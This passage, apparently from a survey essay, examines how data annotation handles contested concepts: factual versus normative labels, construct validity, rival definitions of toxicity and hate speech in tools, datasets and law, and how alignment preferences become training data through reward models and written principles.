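The gap also appears in models. When tested against direct verdicts, models the researchers trained on the facts group's labels were less accurate than models trained on direct verdicts, and they wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%, although the forum results varied a lot between training runs.

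This comparison treats the direct verdicts as correct. Someone could object that a person who sees a short skirt but finds no violation has misapplied the rule, so the verdicts are the faulty labels. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that an automated system should reproduce the judgements people reach, and that many institutions do not settle the facts first. Juries usually return a verdict without reporting separate findings of fact, and US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes out the reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues still leave open which procedure is correct.

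Which labels to use seems to depend on what the rule is for. A school that wants its dress code applied exactly as written should use the factual labels, and a school that expects teachers to exercise discretion should use the verdicts. The designer has to decide what the rule is for before calling either kind of label an error.

Detailed criteria don't remove the difference between judging facts and judging norms. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive and descriptive approaches both collect assessments of (possibly subjective) facts. Asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is still different from asking whether it violates a policy against hate speech.

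### Reasons that the guidelines did not list

Annotators may also judge by considerations that the designer never mentioned. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people assessed 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts, which came from a collection designed to provoke unsafe images. Annotators rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. They could select reasons such as bias, violence or sexual content, and they left 5,372 optional comments.

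Many comments gave reasons outside the listed categories. Annotators mentioned fear 233 times, often in comments on images they did not consider harmful. Some objected to red paint because it looked like blood. The instructions did not mention image quality, but one annotator took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a distorted face in a different image as harmless. Some annotators also judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

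To measure moral reasoning, Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o tag text for six moral concerns, including care for others, equality and purity (which is linked to disgust). It tagged a moral concern in 24.4% of the comments, 7% of the prompts and none of the instructions. Harm ratings tended to be higher when the accompanying comments expressed care, equality or purity. Care and purity were also associated with slightly lower agreement between annotators.

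These percentages are rough. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on posts that trained people had labelled, it found only 19% to 42% of the instances of each concern, and 25% to 69% of its tags were wrong. Purity had the highest share of wrong tags, so the finding about purity and disagreement is especially uncertain. The comments also over-represent a few people. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, together accounting for at least 35% of all comments. The quoted comments are better evidence, because they show directly that some annotators used reasons the guidelines did not list.

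Whether those reasons are acceptable depends on which part of the form the designer relies on. If the task is to detect bias, violence and sexual content, a high harm rating for a distorted face is a mistake. But the question on the form was "How harmful do you find this?", and a person who finds the face disturbing answers it truthfully by giving a high rating.

The question about harm to other people also left room for interpretation, because it did not specify who they were. On a scale from 0 to 4, White annotators gave average ratings of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others. Black annotators gave 1.09 and 1.23, a much smaller difference. Some of this variation may come from annotators imagining different audiences. A designer could reduce that part by specifying the audience.

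### Terms that resist a fixed definition

Philosophers have given reasons to think that many terms of praise and blame may be impossible to define once and for all, so a designer may not be able to prevent such problems by defining "harmful". Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasts two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether it is painted in oils normally agree on what "painted in oils" means, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art often disagree about what should count as art, and examining the picture more closely won't settle that.

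Gallie explains the idea with an imaginary sport that resembles skittles. It has no points or referees, and "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call their team the champions and can defend the claim with good arguments. No general principle ranks speed against spin, so the dispute never ends. It isn't pointless, though, because a fine performance can rationally persuade a wavering supporter to change sides.

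Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes". People use such a concept to credit something with a valued achievement. They can rank the achievement's several parts differently, and what counts as achieving it may change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side also knows that others use the concept differently. Democracy, one of Gallie's examples, can mean chiefly that a majority can remove the government, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching office, or that citizens take part in politics continuously.

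Gallie then considers the objection that the teams might be playing different games under one name. He replies that all the teams are trying to live up to the same admired model of play, and that their rivalry may improve the game. Labels such as "toxic" or "harmful" fit this account only loosely, since they mark faults and have no admired model behind them. Two annotators who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may have separate concepts in mind, such as "likely to drive people away" and "morally wrong". In that case the designer can end the dispute by using two labels.

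Väyrynen (2014), in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, argues that contestability is not special to evaluative terms. Whether a day of long, mild pain is more painful than a day with short bursts of severe pain depends on how we weigh duration against intensity, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Yet "painful", on this view, is a descriptive word. Biologists face similar choices about what counts as a species, and economists about what counts as money. These terms are contestable because they have several dimensions and no fixed way to combine them.

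If this is right, norms and facts differ partly in degree. Väyrynen adds that disputes are harder to resolve when more is at stake. That would explain why annotators and the public argue more about the limits of "harmful" than of "large dog", although a resident whose dog could be evicted for being large might argue just as hard.

Judgements about norms are also harder to bound because many words describe and evaluate at the same time. Philosophers call these words thick, in contrast to thin words such as "good" and "wrong", which describe little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "rude" as a standard example. Philippa Foot argued that anything which causes offence by indicating a lack of respect is rude. If she was right, a guideline could replace "rude" with this description, and annotators would only have to check whether it applies.

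Critics reply that the same approach fails for a word such as "lewd". A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it, and so may refuse to call it lewd. John McDowell went further, arguing that outsiders who don't understand the point of a community's moral term can't predict how members will apply it to new cases. On this view, no checklist of neutral descriptions would reproduce the community's usage.

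Other philosophers think a thick term's meaning has separate descriptive and evaluative parts. But some of them, such as Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, accept that the descriptive part alone does not determine where the term applies. Elstein and Hurka analyse "distributively just" roughly as "good because of certain features of the distribution", without specifying the features, so annotators would still have to judge which features make a distribution good.

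Designers can ask annotators to describe and evaluate in separate steps. For *NoRA* (2026), annotators watched scenes filmed with a wearable camera. They first listed 5 to 10 visible facts, avoiding words such as "rude" or "inappropriate" where an observable description would do. They then linked these facts to reasons for acting, such as safety, privacy or politeness. The second step still requires a judgement about norms, but a reader can see which facts an annotator relied on.

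Factual judgements are hard to separate fully from normative ones. Balagopalan and colleagues left "sexually provocative" out of their dress code to keep the features factual, but their forum rule included "obscene language", and "obscene" arguably mixes description and evaluation as much as "lewd" does. Some people in the facts group may therefore have been judging norms already, which would narrow the gap for comments. This can't fully explain the small gap, because the gap was also small for clothing, where the features are more plainly factual.

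### Whether a label captures the concept

Even when annotators agree, their labels may not measure what the designer intended. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) distinguish a construct, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the way it is measured. They give the example of models that select patients in the United States for extra medical support. The construct was the patients' need for care, and the models used the cost of their past care to predict it. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of White patients with similar needs. In one model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

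An agreement coefficient would not reveal this problem. It is evidence only of reliability, meaning that a measurement gives the same result when somebody repeats it, whereas construct validity concerns whether the measurement captures the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach list several questions for assessing validity, which they treat as a matter of degree:

- Does the operationalisation cover all the relevant parts of the construct, and nothing else?
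- Do the results match other, well-validated measurements of the same construct?
- Do they follow some different construct too closely?
- Do they predict what the construct should predict?
- What happens when people use them?

The second question applies directly to the experiment on facts and violations, but the mismatch alone does not show which kind of label better measures "breaks the rule".

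The first question is especially hard to answer for contested constructs, because people disagree about what the relevant parts are. Some research traditions therefore require researchers to agree on one understanding of a construct before measuring it. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical, since researchers often want to measure contested constructs such as fairness. They ask only that researchers state which understanding they are using.

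This also helps sort disagreements. Two teachers may agree that a dress code exists to keep pupils safe in workshops, but disagree about whether sleeve length is a good measure of safety. They can check accident records. If one teacher thinks the code exists to enforce modesty, the records can't settle the disagreement, because it is about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such differences openly as questions of value, because those affected by a system can hardly take part when the dispute appears only as a choice between formulas.

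Developers often skip this step. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In that review, more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. For slightly less than half, the creators reported no argument or evidence that the test measured the intended concept.

### Setting limits for a contested concept

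A contested concept can still have clear cases. Gallie accepts that some moral judgements "command universal assent", and people in the eight-country study that Röttger and colleagues cite agreed in how they judged support for mass murder. A designer can treat a label that departs from such a judgement as a probable error while accepting several labels for disputed items. But apparently clear cases still need checking because, as Väyrynen notes, some disputes may concern the core of a concept and not only its margins.

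People can agree on a rule for a particular purpose without agreeing on the concept. If a hospital runs short of painkillers, its staff can decide to treat the most intense pain first without settling whether intensity generally matters more than duration. Similarly, courts that require a unanimous jury have a rule for when the evidence is sufficient to convict, even though jurors may have different ideas of what counts as, say, dehumanising speech.

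*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) applies such a rule to labels. An AI assistant that fills in forms has to determine which personal information each form needs. Eight people rated 714 pairs of a form and a type of information on a five-point scale. The researchers counted information as necessary only if none of the eight disagreed, because they wanted to capture norms that people share. Where they found an existing norm that applied, they used it instead of the ratings.

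This rule protects privacy, but fewer forms get completed. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of objecting by mistake to information that a form needs. All eight will avoid the mistake only 66% of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup>), so the rule would exclude about a third of the necessary information. With three raters, it would exclude 14%. A strict rule may still be right for medical records, where disclosure can do lasting harm, but its strictness depends on the number of raters, so that number is part of the limit.

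The difficulty of a concept does little to justify a low agreement score. For *ValueScope* (2024), three graduate students compared pairs of online comments on five norms, judging, for example, which comment was more formal. After training sessions and several revisions of the guidelines, Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, below the usual minimum of 0.67. The researchers called this a solid foundation, given how subtle norms are. That subtlety may well explain the score, but it doesn't show that the labels are good enough to check a model, which is how the researchers used them.

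## Toxicity and hate speech: rival definitions and rival limits

For most of the past decade, people usually measured a comment's toxicity by sending it to Perspective, a free tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a score from 0 to 1. At its peak, the tool handled 500 million requests a day. Newspapers used it to moderate readers' comments, and AI developers used it to filter training data and test language models. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. The service will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen and that it will not directly help users move to another.

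### What counts as toxic

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled Perspective's training data worked under a looser rule, by which either condition was enough. Under that rule, an annotator who considers swearing rude could correctly label a cheerful comment about a football result toxic because it contains swearing, even if nobody would leave because of it, whereas the same label would be an error under Jigsaw's published definition.

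The condition about leaving requires annotators to predict how other people will behave, and the evidence is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Other researchers found that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies than non-toxic ones. Neither result rules out people leaving, since the target of an attack may go while others join in. The definition doesn't specify whose departure counts, so annotators have to decide.

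Jigsaw labelled each training comment with the share of annotators who found it toxic, so a comment that 3 of 10 found toxic was labelled 0.3 (Bhandari, 2023, *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*). This preserves the minority's view, but the scores that Perspective gives to new comments are not shares of annotators. Jigsaw adjusted those scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real forum. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of people would object, and a researcher who chooses 0.7 as the cut-off can't tell how much disagreement it allows.

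Other tools have inherited Jigsaw's definition. Jigsaw ran a public competition using about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. Newer models such as Llama Guard instead apply a written policy supplied by developers, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic.

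Erasmus University Rotterdam's *What content is "toxic" enough to justify removal?* summarises work by Aviv Barnoy and colleagues, who offer a rival definition of toxicity as a violation of conversational norms. Under this definition, annotators would need to know where a comment appeared, because a joke that is normal among friends may break the norms of a support group. Perspective receives only the text, so it gives a comment the same score wherever it appears.

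### What counts as hate speech

Toxicity covers rudeness to anyone, while hate speech concerns people's membership of a group. *Hate Speech Criteria* illustrates the difference with the comment "They should lock you up!" This is threatening, but it isn't hate speech, even if the target belongs to a minority. It becomes hate speech if the writer adds a slur for that minority, because the slur connects the threat to the group.

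A polite comment can also be hate speech without being toxic in Jigsaw's sense. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) use the United Nations' definition, which covers language that attacks people for who they are or is "pejorative or discriminatory" about them. They include subtle stereotypes, which a writer can express politely. But Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure hate speech without mentioning the mismatch.

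Legal definitions of hate speech differ between countries. Belgian law protects people from hate speech based on their language, but Dutch law does not. Dutch law prohibits inciting violence, hatred or discrimination against people because of their race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, hetero- or homosexuality, or disability. It also prohibits insulting a group on any of these grounds except gender. An insult to all Muslims can therefore be hate speech in the Netherlands when the same insult to all women is not. Dutch law leaves ample room for criticism of a religion, as opposed to its members, but the two can be hard to separate, as in the slogan "#BanIslam".

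### One post under several definitions

Suppose a woman posts, "Can't wait to march with my fellow dykes on Saturday." "Dyke" is an insult for lesbians that many lesbians now use with pride. The table lists the labels an annotator could reasonably defend after seeing only the text.

| Definition | Deciding question | Acceptable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, as published | Is the post rude and also likely to drive people away? | not toxic |
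| Perspective, as labelled | Is it rude, or likely to drive people away? | toxic; not toxic |
| Violation of conversational norms | Does this forum accept such language? | depends on the forum |
| United Nations | Is the language pejorative? | hate speech; not hate speech |
| Dutch law | Does it incite hatred or insult a group? | not hate speech |
| Definition with an exemption for reclaimed slurs | Is the writer a lesbian who is reclaiming the word? | unclear from the text |

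The United Nations' definition allows both labels because "pejorative" can describe either the word's usual meaning or the way this writer uses it. Some of the other verdicts are arguable too. For example, an annotator who considers the word insulting no matter who uses it would find a group insult under Dutch law. A designer who wants to rule out that reading has to add an instruction about reclaimed slurs.

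Such an instruction only helps if annotators know who is writing. If a man posted the same sentence to mock the march, the exemption would not apply. *Hate Speech Criteria* reviews the definitions behind 20 English hate-speech datasets, and none of those definitions mentions the speaker's characteristics. Users of these datasets therefore can't learn from the definitions how annotators should have treated reclaimed slurs. Models may score reclaimed slurs as toxic by default. Detoxify's documentation warns that the model scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

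The aggregation rule can also move the limit after everyone has labelled the post. In AfriHate, a collection in 15 African languages, three or four annotators labelled each text "hate", "abuse" or "neutral". Belay, Ahmad and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) that when four annotators split two against two, as happened in five of the languages, the creators gave priority to "hate", so two votes were enough for "hate" but not for "neutral". Under this rule, an even split over the reclaimed slur would make it hate speech. A project that wanted to avoid wrongly removing posts would choose the opposite rule.

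### Building a definition for a task

*Hate Speech Criteria* does not propose one correct definition. Its authors, who include specialists in criminal law and communication science, break the definition into five decisions that a designer should make for each task:

1. **Target groups:** which groups count. A study of sexism may include only women, while a tool that supports the police has to follow national law.
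2. **Social status:** whether hate speech can target a dominant group. The designer may answer yes, no, or only in severe cases such as calls for violence.
3. **Speaker:** whether it matters who is writing, for instance a member of the target group, an artist or a politician.
4. **Reference to the group:** which signs connect the abuse to the group. The text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur.
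5. **Possible consequences:** whether the text must be liable to incite violence or hatred, or whether inciting discrimination or insulting the group is enough.

As an example, the paper turns Dutch law into a series of questions for texts that contain some abuse. Annotators decide whether the target belongs to a protected group, whether the text refers to that group, and whether it incites violence, hatred or discrimination, or insults the group. If it only insults the group, they also decide whether the insult is based on something other than gender. A "no" to any question about the target or the reference ends the process with the label "not hate speech". Annotators also mark whether the speaker is an artist or politician at work, but leave the legal weight of this to a judge.

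A designer can leave one decision open and fix the others. In a second example, researchers want to know which groups people regard as possible victims of hate speech. Annotators decide this for themselves, while the instructions specify the kind of reference and the consequences. Annotators answer each question separately, which makes their disagreements easier to interpret. With a single yes/no label, one person might answer "no" to "I hate boomers" because boomers aren't a suitable target group, while another might accept boomers as a target group but answer "no" because the sentence doesn't incite anything. Their disagreement about boomers wouldn't show up in the labels.

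The five decisions still leave much to the annotator. "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both incite violence, so guidelines need to specify how severe the threat must be. The speaker's position can matter too. A claim that female comedians aren't funny does little harm coming from an unknown account but could damage careers coming from the president of a comedians' union. The method doesn't establish which choices are right, and its authors call the Dutch exception for gender debatable.

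### Whether hate speech is a matter of opinion

Röttger and colleagues consider labelling hate speech a highly subjective task, for which "there is no single objective truth". People hold very different beliefs about hate speech, and a dataset designer can either survey these beliefs or choose one and write it into the guidelines.

Cercas Curry and colleagues object that this confuses hate with offence. Offence is a personal reaction, and only the person who feels it can report how strong it is. An American is more likely than a European to take offence when someone burns the US flag, and neither is mistaken. They argue that racism and sexism, by contrast, depend on stereotypes that a society shares. A researcher can catalogue a culture's stereotypes about women without believing them. Whether a comment expresses one of these stereotypes therefore has a correct answer for a given society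 and period, even if no reader takes offence.

Cercas Curry and colleagues call this position relativism, in which a culture sets the standard, as opposed to subjectivism, in which each person's judgement is valid for that person. They give the example "women need to be protected", which they consider sexist because it implies that women are weaker, though many readers would find it harmless or even kind. A descriptive task would accept both "sexist" and "not sexist" as labels. They accept only "sexist", and think an annotator who disagrees has failed to recognise a stereotype. They add that people avoid calling a statement sexist if they agree with it, because they don't want to be called sexist themselves.

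They recommend labelling hate and offence separately. Annotators could then give any sincere answer about how offended they are, while the guidelines limit the acceptable answers about stereotypes. This is useful whichever side is right, because a single question about "hateful" posts makes annotators guess whether the designer means hate or offence.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. A designer who follows Röttger and colleagues could write a definition based on stereotypes and require everyone to apply it. Röttger and colleagues also warn that marginalised people's beliefs may be disregarded if nobody includes them when choosing the rule. The two sides disagree about why a label should be treated as correct. For Röttger and colleagues, a label is correct if it follows the rule the designer chose for the intended use. Cercas Curry and colleagues would say that the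 rule itself can be wrong about what sexism is. Under their view, someone who disputes a label has more grounds for doing so, but also has to show what the society's norms are.

However, the presence of a stereotype is not a reliable test on its own. "It's wrong to say that women belong in the kitchen" repeats a stereotype in order to reject it, while a threat combined with a slur may express no belief about the group. Guidelines would have to count a stereotype only when the writer endorses it, and also cover attacks that contain none. Cercas Curry and colleagues also accept that norms are "inherently fuzzy at the border", and that researchers often work with comments near that border. Their case is strongest for stereotypes that are well documented but easy to overlook because many people accept them.

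### Finding competent annotators

If hate speech labels can be right or wrong, some people will be better at recognising hate speech than others. Cercas Curry and colleagues think that annotators can largely judge only forms of prejudice within their own experience, and that no guidelines can replace a lifetime of that experience. But Bhandari argues that annotators with a precise codebook don't need to share the victims' background, because the codebook already limits subjectivity. Röttger and colleagues obtained high agreement with detailed guidelines, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because annotators who all miss the same insult also agree.

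As evidence, Cercas Curry and colleagues cite Larimore and colleagues (2021), who found white annotators far less competent than Black annotators at identifying racism against Black people. This supports their conclusion only if the Black annotators' labels are correct, which is the point in dispute. A 2021 study of cyberbullying by Kim and colleagues, which Bhandari describes, is a little less open to this objection. They compared the labels people gave their own posts with those outsiders gave, and found that the outsiders were less likely to notice implicit references to bullying. The author of a post presumably knows what it alludes to, so the gap is at least partly due to a lack of information and not just a difference of opinion.

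Cercas Curry and colleagues admit that it is probably impossible to find annotators with the right experience for every item, or even to know what that experience would be. A comment about a Black Muslim woman may draw on stereotypes about race, religion and gender, and an annotator familiar with one may miss another. The researchers suggest letting annotators mark items they lack the experience to judge. This would help with unfamiliar slang, but not when an annotator fails to notice a stereotype and so sees no reason to mark the item.

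They also warn against letting a majority without the relevant experience outvote a minority that has it. A project that follows this advice needs to identify the minority in advance. Otherwise it may call annotators competent whenever they give the answer the designer expected.

### How far background explains disagreement

Several studies have found that groups differ, on average, in what they rate as offensive or toxic. One is the 2022 project by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which had 641 annotators and only 15 texts. Bhandari reports that Black annotators were more likely than white annotators to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. Judgements of posts in African American English also varied with annotators' political views. Röttger and colleagues cite another study in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate randomly chosen social media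 comments as toxic.

An average difference between groups may predict little about one person. If 60% of one group and 45% of another call a post toxic, the best guess is "toxic" for members of the first group and "not toxic" for members of the second. These guesses are right for only 60% of the first group and 55% of the second. A study with many annotators and 15 posts can measure group differences on those posts quite well, but it can't show how common such differences are across a whole dataset.

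In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) examined disagreement among people from the same country. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic from videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's behaviour. Two men and one woman from each country labelled that country's comments as sexist or not. All nine annotators were citizens who had been born in their country and still lived there, and they were between 20 and 31 years old.

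The researchers told annotators to label a comment sexist if it excused harm to women, encouraged stereotypes about them, belittled them or discriminated against them. The guidelines described eight types of sexism, including benevolent sexism, and five categories of comment that mention women without being sexist. Each type came with an example in the annotators' own dialect.

| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
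|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 |
| Sexist by majority vote | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Comments that split the annotators | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.486 | 0.565 | 0.533 |
| Share labelled sexist, by annotator | 36.7–49.2% | 32.4–36.2% | 33.2–55.3% |

Annotators disagreed about 34.1% of comments, although they shared a country, a dialect and a detailed definition. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers hid 450 clear test items among the comments and every annotator got at least 95.3% of them right. Annotators also repeated their earlier answers on an average of 93.4% of the 96 comments they saw twice. Annotators may have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, which the clear items wouldn't reveal.

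In the Moroccan group, the annotator who used the label least called 33.2% of the comments sexist, while the majority vote called 49.2% sexist. The other two annotators must therefore have outvoted this person on at least 16% of the comments. If another Moroccan with a similar threshold had replaced one of those two, many of these comments could have received the opposite gold label under the same written definition.

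The study can't establish what caused these differences. Each group had only one woman, so the effect of gender can't be separated from her personal opinions, and the researchers did not compare countries directly because no comment went to more than one group. The 34.1% figure doesn't apply to YouTube in general, since the researchers deliberately included more comments that a language model had flagged as sexist. They introduced the citizenship and birthplace requirements after a pilot in which some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. The requirements were a reasonable way to match annotators to the dialect, but they probably also removed some disagreement before the main study began.

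If background explains only part of the variation, a project can group people by their answers instead. Belay and colleagues do this for 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of which record nothing about the annotators except an ID number. They calculate how closely each pair of annotators agrees on the texts both have labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa. An algorithm then sorts the annotators into groups with high agreement, and each group gets its own label for each text. Models trained on these labels performed better than models trained on majority votes. But Belay and colleagues measured performance against the majority vote, so the result doesn't show that the models represent minority views better. The method also doesn't explain why the members of a group agree, and they may share a view of sexism or have misread the same instruction.

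### When annotators share a norm

Bazaid and Zubiaga's data also provide a hard case for the claim that norms supply the correct answer. They gave their annotators' definition of sexism to GPT-5.6 Terra, a large language model, and found that it labelled too many comments sexist compared with the annotators' majority vote. They examined 89 of these errors, all on comments that two smaller models trained on the annotators' labels had classified correctly. The largest category, with 35 comments, was religious advice or rules about modesty. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 "not sexist". One Egyptian commenter, for example, told a "sister" that wearing the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice.

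Cercas Curry and colleagues' position supports two opposite verdicts on this comment. If the standard is what people in the commenter's society regard as sexist, the annotators are right and the model is wrong. But they also argue that a society can accept sexist beliefs so widely that its members don't recognise them. They quote the European Institute for Gender Equality, which links sexism to beliefs about the roles women and men should play. A rule about how women must dress arguably expresses such a belief, in which case the model is right.

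Asking people with relevant experience doesn't settle the question here. Each group included a woman from the country in question, and she agreed with the two men on all 23 comments. One young woman can't speak for all the women of her country, and others there may well object to such advice. The annotators did label as sexist some comments that police women's modesty. They seem to have distinguished religious advice from attacks on a woman's behaviour, although a single researcher sorted the comments into these categories.

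Röttger and colleagues' approach avoids the problem by treating the labels only as a record of how three young Egyptians judge the comment. A platform could then adopt their view or write a different rule. This doesn't answer whether the comment is sexist, which someone harmed by it might want to know. Cercas Curry and colleagues are right that a comment can be prejudiced even if a person takes no offence at it. But shared norms can limit the acceptable labels only after somebody has specified whose norms apply. A designer who specifies this has made a prescriptive choice and should write it into the guidelines.

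The choice also affects how accurate a model looks. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two Moroccan annotators who used "sexist" most often on 83% to 85% of the test comments, but with the third on only 73%. A developer who had recruited three people like the third would have judged the model considerably worse.

### Toxicity as dirt

Calling a comment "toxic" suggests that its harm can be measured without asking the people who read it, as a chemist can test water without asking the people who drink it. Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie (2023), in *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, argue that people use "health" and "toxicity" to justify removing content while treating the words' meaning as self-evident. Iyer (2024), in *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation*, reports that Gibson and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to be more sceptical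 of how easily these terms are carried from one setting to another.

Nanna Thylstrup and Zeerak Talat (2020) compare toxicity to dirt, drawing on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who wrote that "where there is dirt, there is system". Soil from a flowerbed becomes dirt when it lands on a carpet, because it breaks the order people have established in the room. On this account, "toxic" marks the boundary of what a community accepts, not a property of the text. Some moderators describe their work in similar terms. One quoted in Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) says the job is to "clean up the dirt".

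Cercas Curry and colleagues use the same idea to explain why a sexist comment matters to a community beyond the offence it causes. The comment unsettles the community, and its members reaffirm what they stand for by deciding it is unacceptable. The community sets this boundary, so researchers who want to locate it have to keep negotiating with the people concerned. A fixed definition will become outdated as the community's norms change.

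Under this comparison, a label can still be wrong, because an annotator can misapply a community's rule. Once a household has a rule against muddy shoes on the carpet, anyone can see when a visitor breaks it. The comparison is less helpful for judging the rule itself. A forum whose members agree to tolerate racist jokes also has a boundary, and Douglas's idea alone gives no reason to prefer a different one. Some of what communities reject, such as credible threats, also does harm regardless of where they draw the line.

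The account works best for cases like reclaimed slurs. "My fellow dykes" is ordinary in a forum for lesbians but probably unacceptable on a primary school's noticeboard. Annotators for the two sites could label the phrase differently and both be correct, whereas Perspective would give it the same score on both.

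## Alignment: who decides what a good answer is

Labels such as "toxic" and "hateful" mark what a system should avoid. A chatbot can avoid everything hateful and still give useless answers, so its developers also need labels for the answers they want. They usually refer to the goal of producing such answers as "alignment". The labels depend on whose idea of a good answer the annotators apply.

### How alignment becomes data

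Annotators can score one answer at a time, choose the better of two, write an ideal answer, rewrite a poor one, or explain what is wrong with it. Chatbot developers mostly use comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first collect annotators' choices between answers. They then train a separate model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers annotators preferred. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

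The usual formula for turning choices into scores is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where *P* is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the answers' scores. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one. The formula fits these choices if the brief answer scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Perhaps 60 people firmly want brevity and 40 firmly want detail. Or perhaps all 100 are nearly indifferent, and each has a 60% chance of picking the brief answer. The gap in scores is 0.41 either way, and the last stage of training pushes the chatbot towards brief answers for everyone, although developers usually limit how far it can move from its starting point. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, cite an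 argument by Siththaranjan and colleagues that combining preferences can favour the majority's opinion and ignore minorities. Reward models can therefore have much the same effect as majority vote, even though nobody counts votes on any single answer.

Developers can also write down principles and let a model apply them. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model uses a written principle to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model also uses such principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices replace people's judgements of which answer is more harmful. One principle is that the model should find everything "harmful, unethical, or socially biased" in its last answer. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, point out that the principle doesn't define these words, although some of the others are more precise.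 The unwritten limits of "unethical" then depend on what the judging model learned from its training data.

### A word that everyone can support

Kirk and colleagues compare "alignment" to an empty signifier, a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier has no fixed meaning, so groups with different aims can all support it while each gives it their own meaning. A campaign slogan such as "change" can unite voters who want opposite changes. Laclau thought such words also serve power, because a group can present its own meaning as everybody's.

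Hardly anyone objects to aligned AI in principle, but different researchers have used the term to mean AI that matches people's standards, wants, intentions or goals, or the preferences people would have under ideal conditions. These can conflict. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an angry email wants to send it now, but may wish tomorrow that they hadn't. Helping them send it would satisfy what they want now but might go against what they would prefer after reflection.

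Developers can be vague about what a good answer is until they have to write a labelling task. Kirk and colleagues argue that they then make two decisions. They choose which dimensions of an answer to measure, either broad ("Which answer is better?") or specific (honesty, harmlessness). They also choose whether to define those dimensions (prescriptive annotation) or let annotators interpret them (descriptive annotation). An alignment project has to pick the concept it will measure, which a hate-speech project has already named.

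The two decisions give four combinations, and Kirk and colleagues found datasets for each:

- **Broad and prescriptive:** Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked annotators which summary of a text was best. The guidelines then described a good summary in detail, for example as a shorter text that serves the same purpose as the original.
- **Broad and descriptive:** Zheng and colleagues let internet users compare the answers of two chatbots. Users could vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and nobody told them what "better" meant.
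- **Specific and prescriptive:** Thoppilan and colleagues, at Google, named safety, informativeness and quality as their targets. They defined safety by objectives derived from the company's own AI principles, though they still told annotators to use common sense in places.
- **Specific and descriptive:** Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, wanted a helpful and harmless assistant but did not define either word. They wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

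The combination determines which disagreements are errors. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Answer A recommends calling a pest controller, in two sentences. Answer B explains at length how to get rid of the nest with an insecticide. The questions and instructions below are invented.

| Question | Instructions | Acceptable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | none | A; B |
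| Which answer is better? | Shorter answers are better. | A |
| Which answer is less harmful? | none | A; B |
| Which answer is more helpful? | A helpful answer lets the user finish the job without further help. | B |

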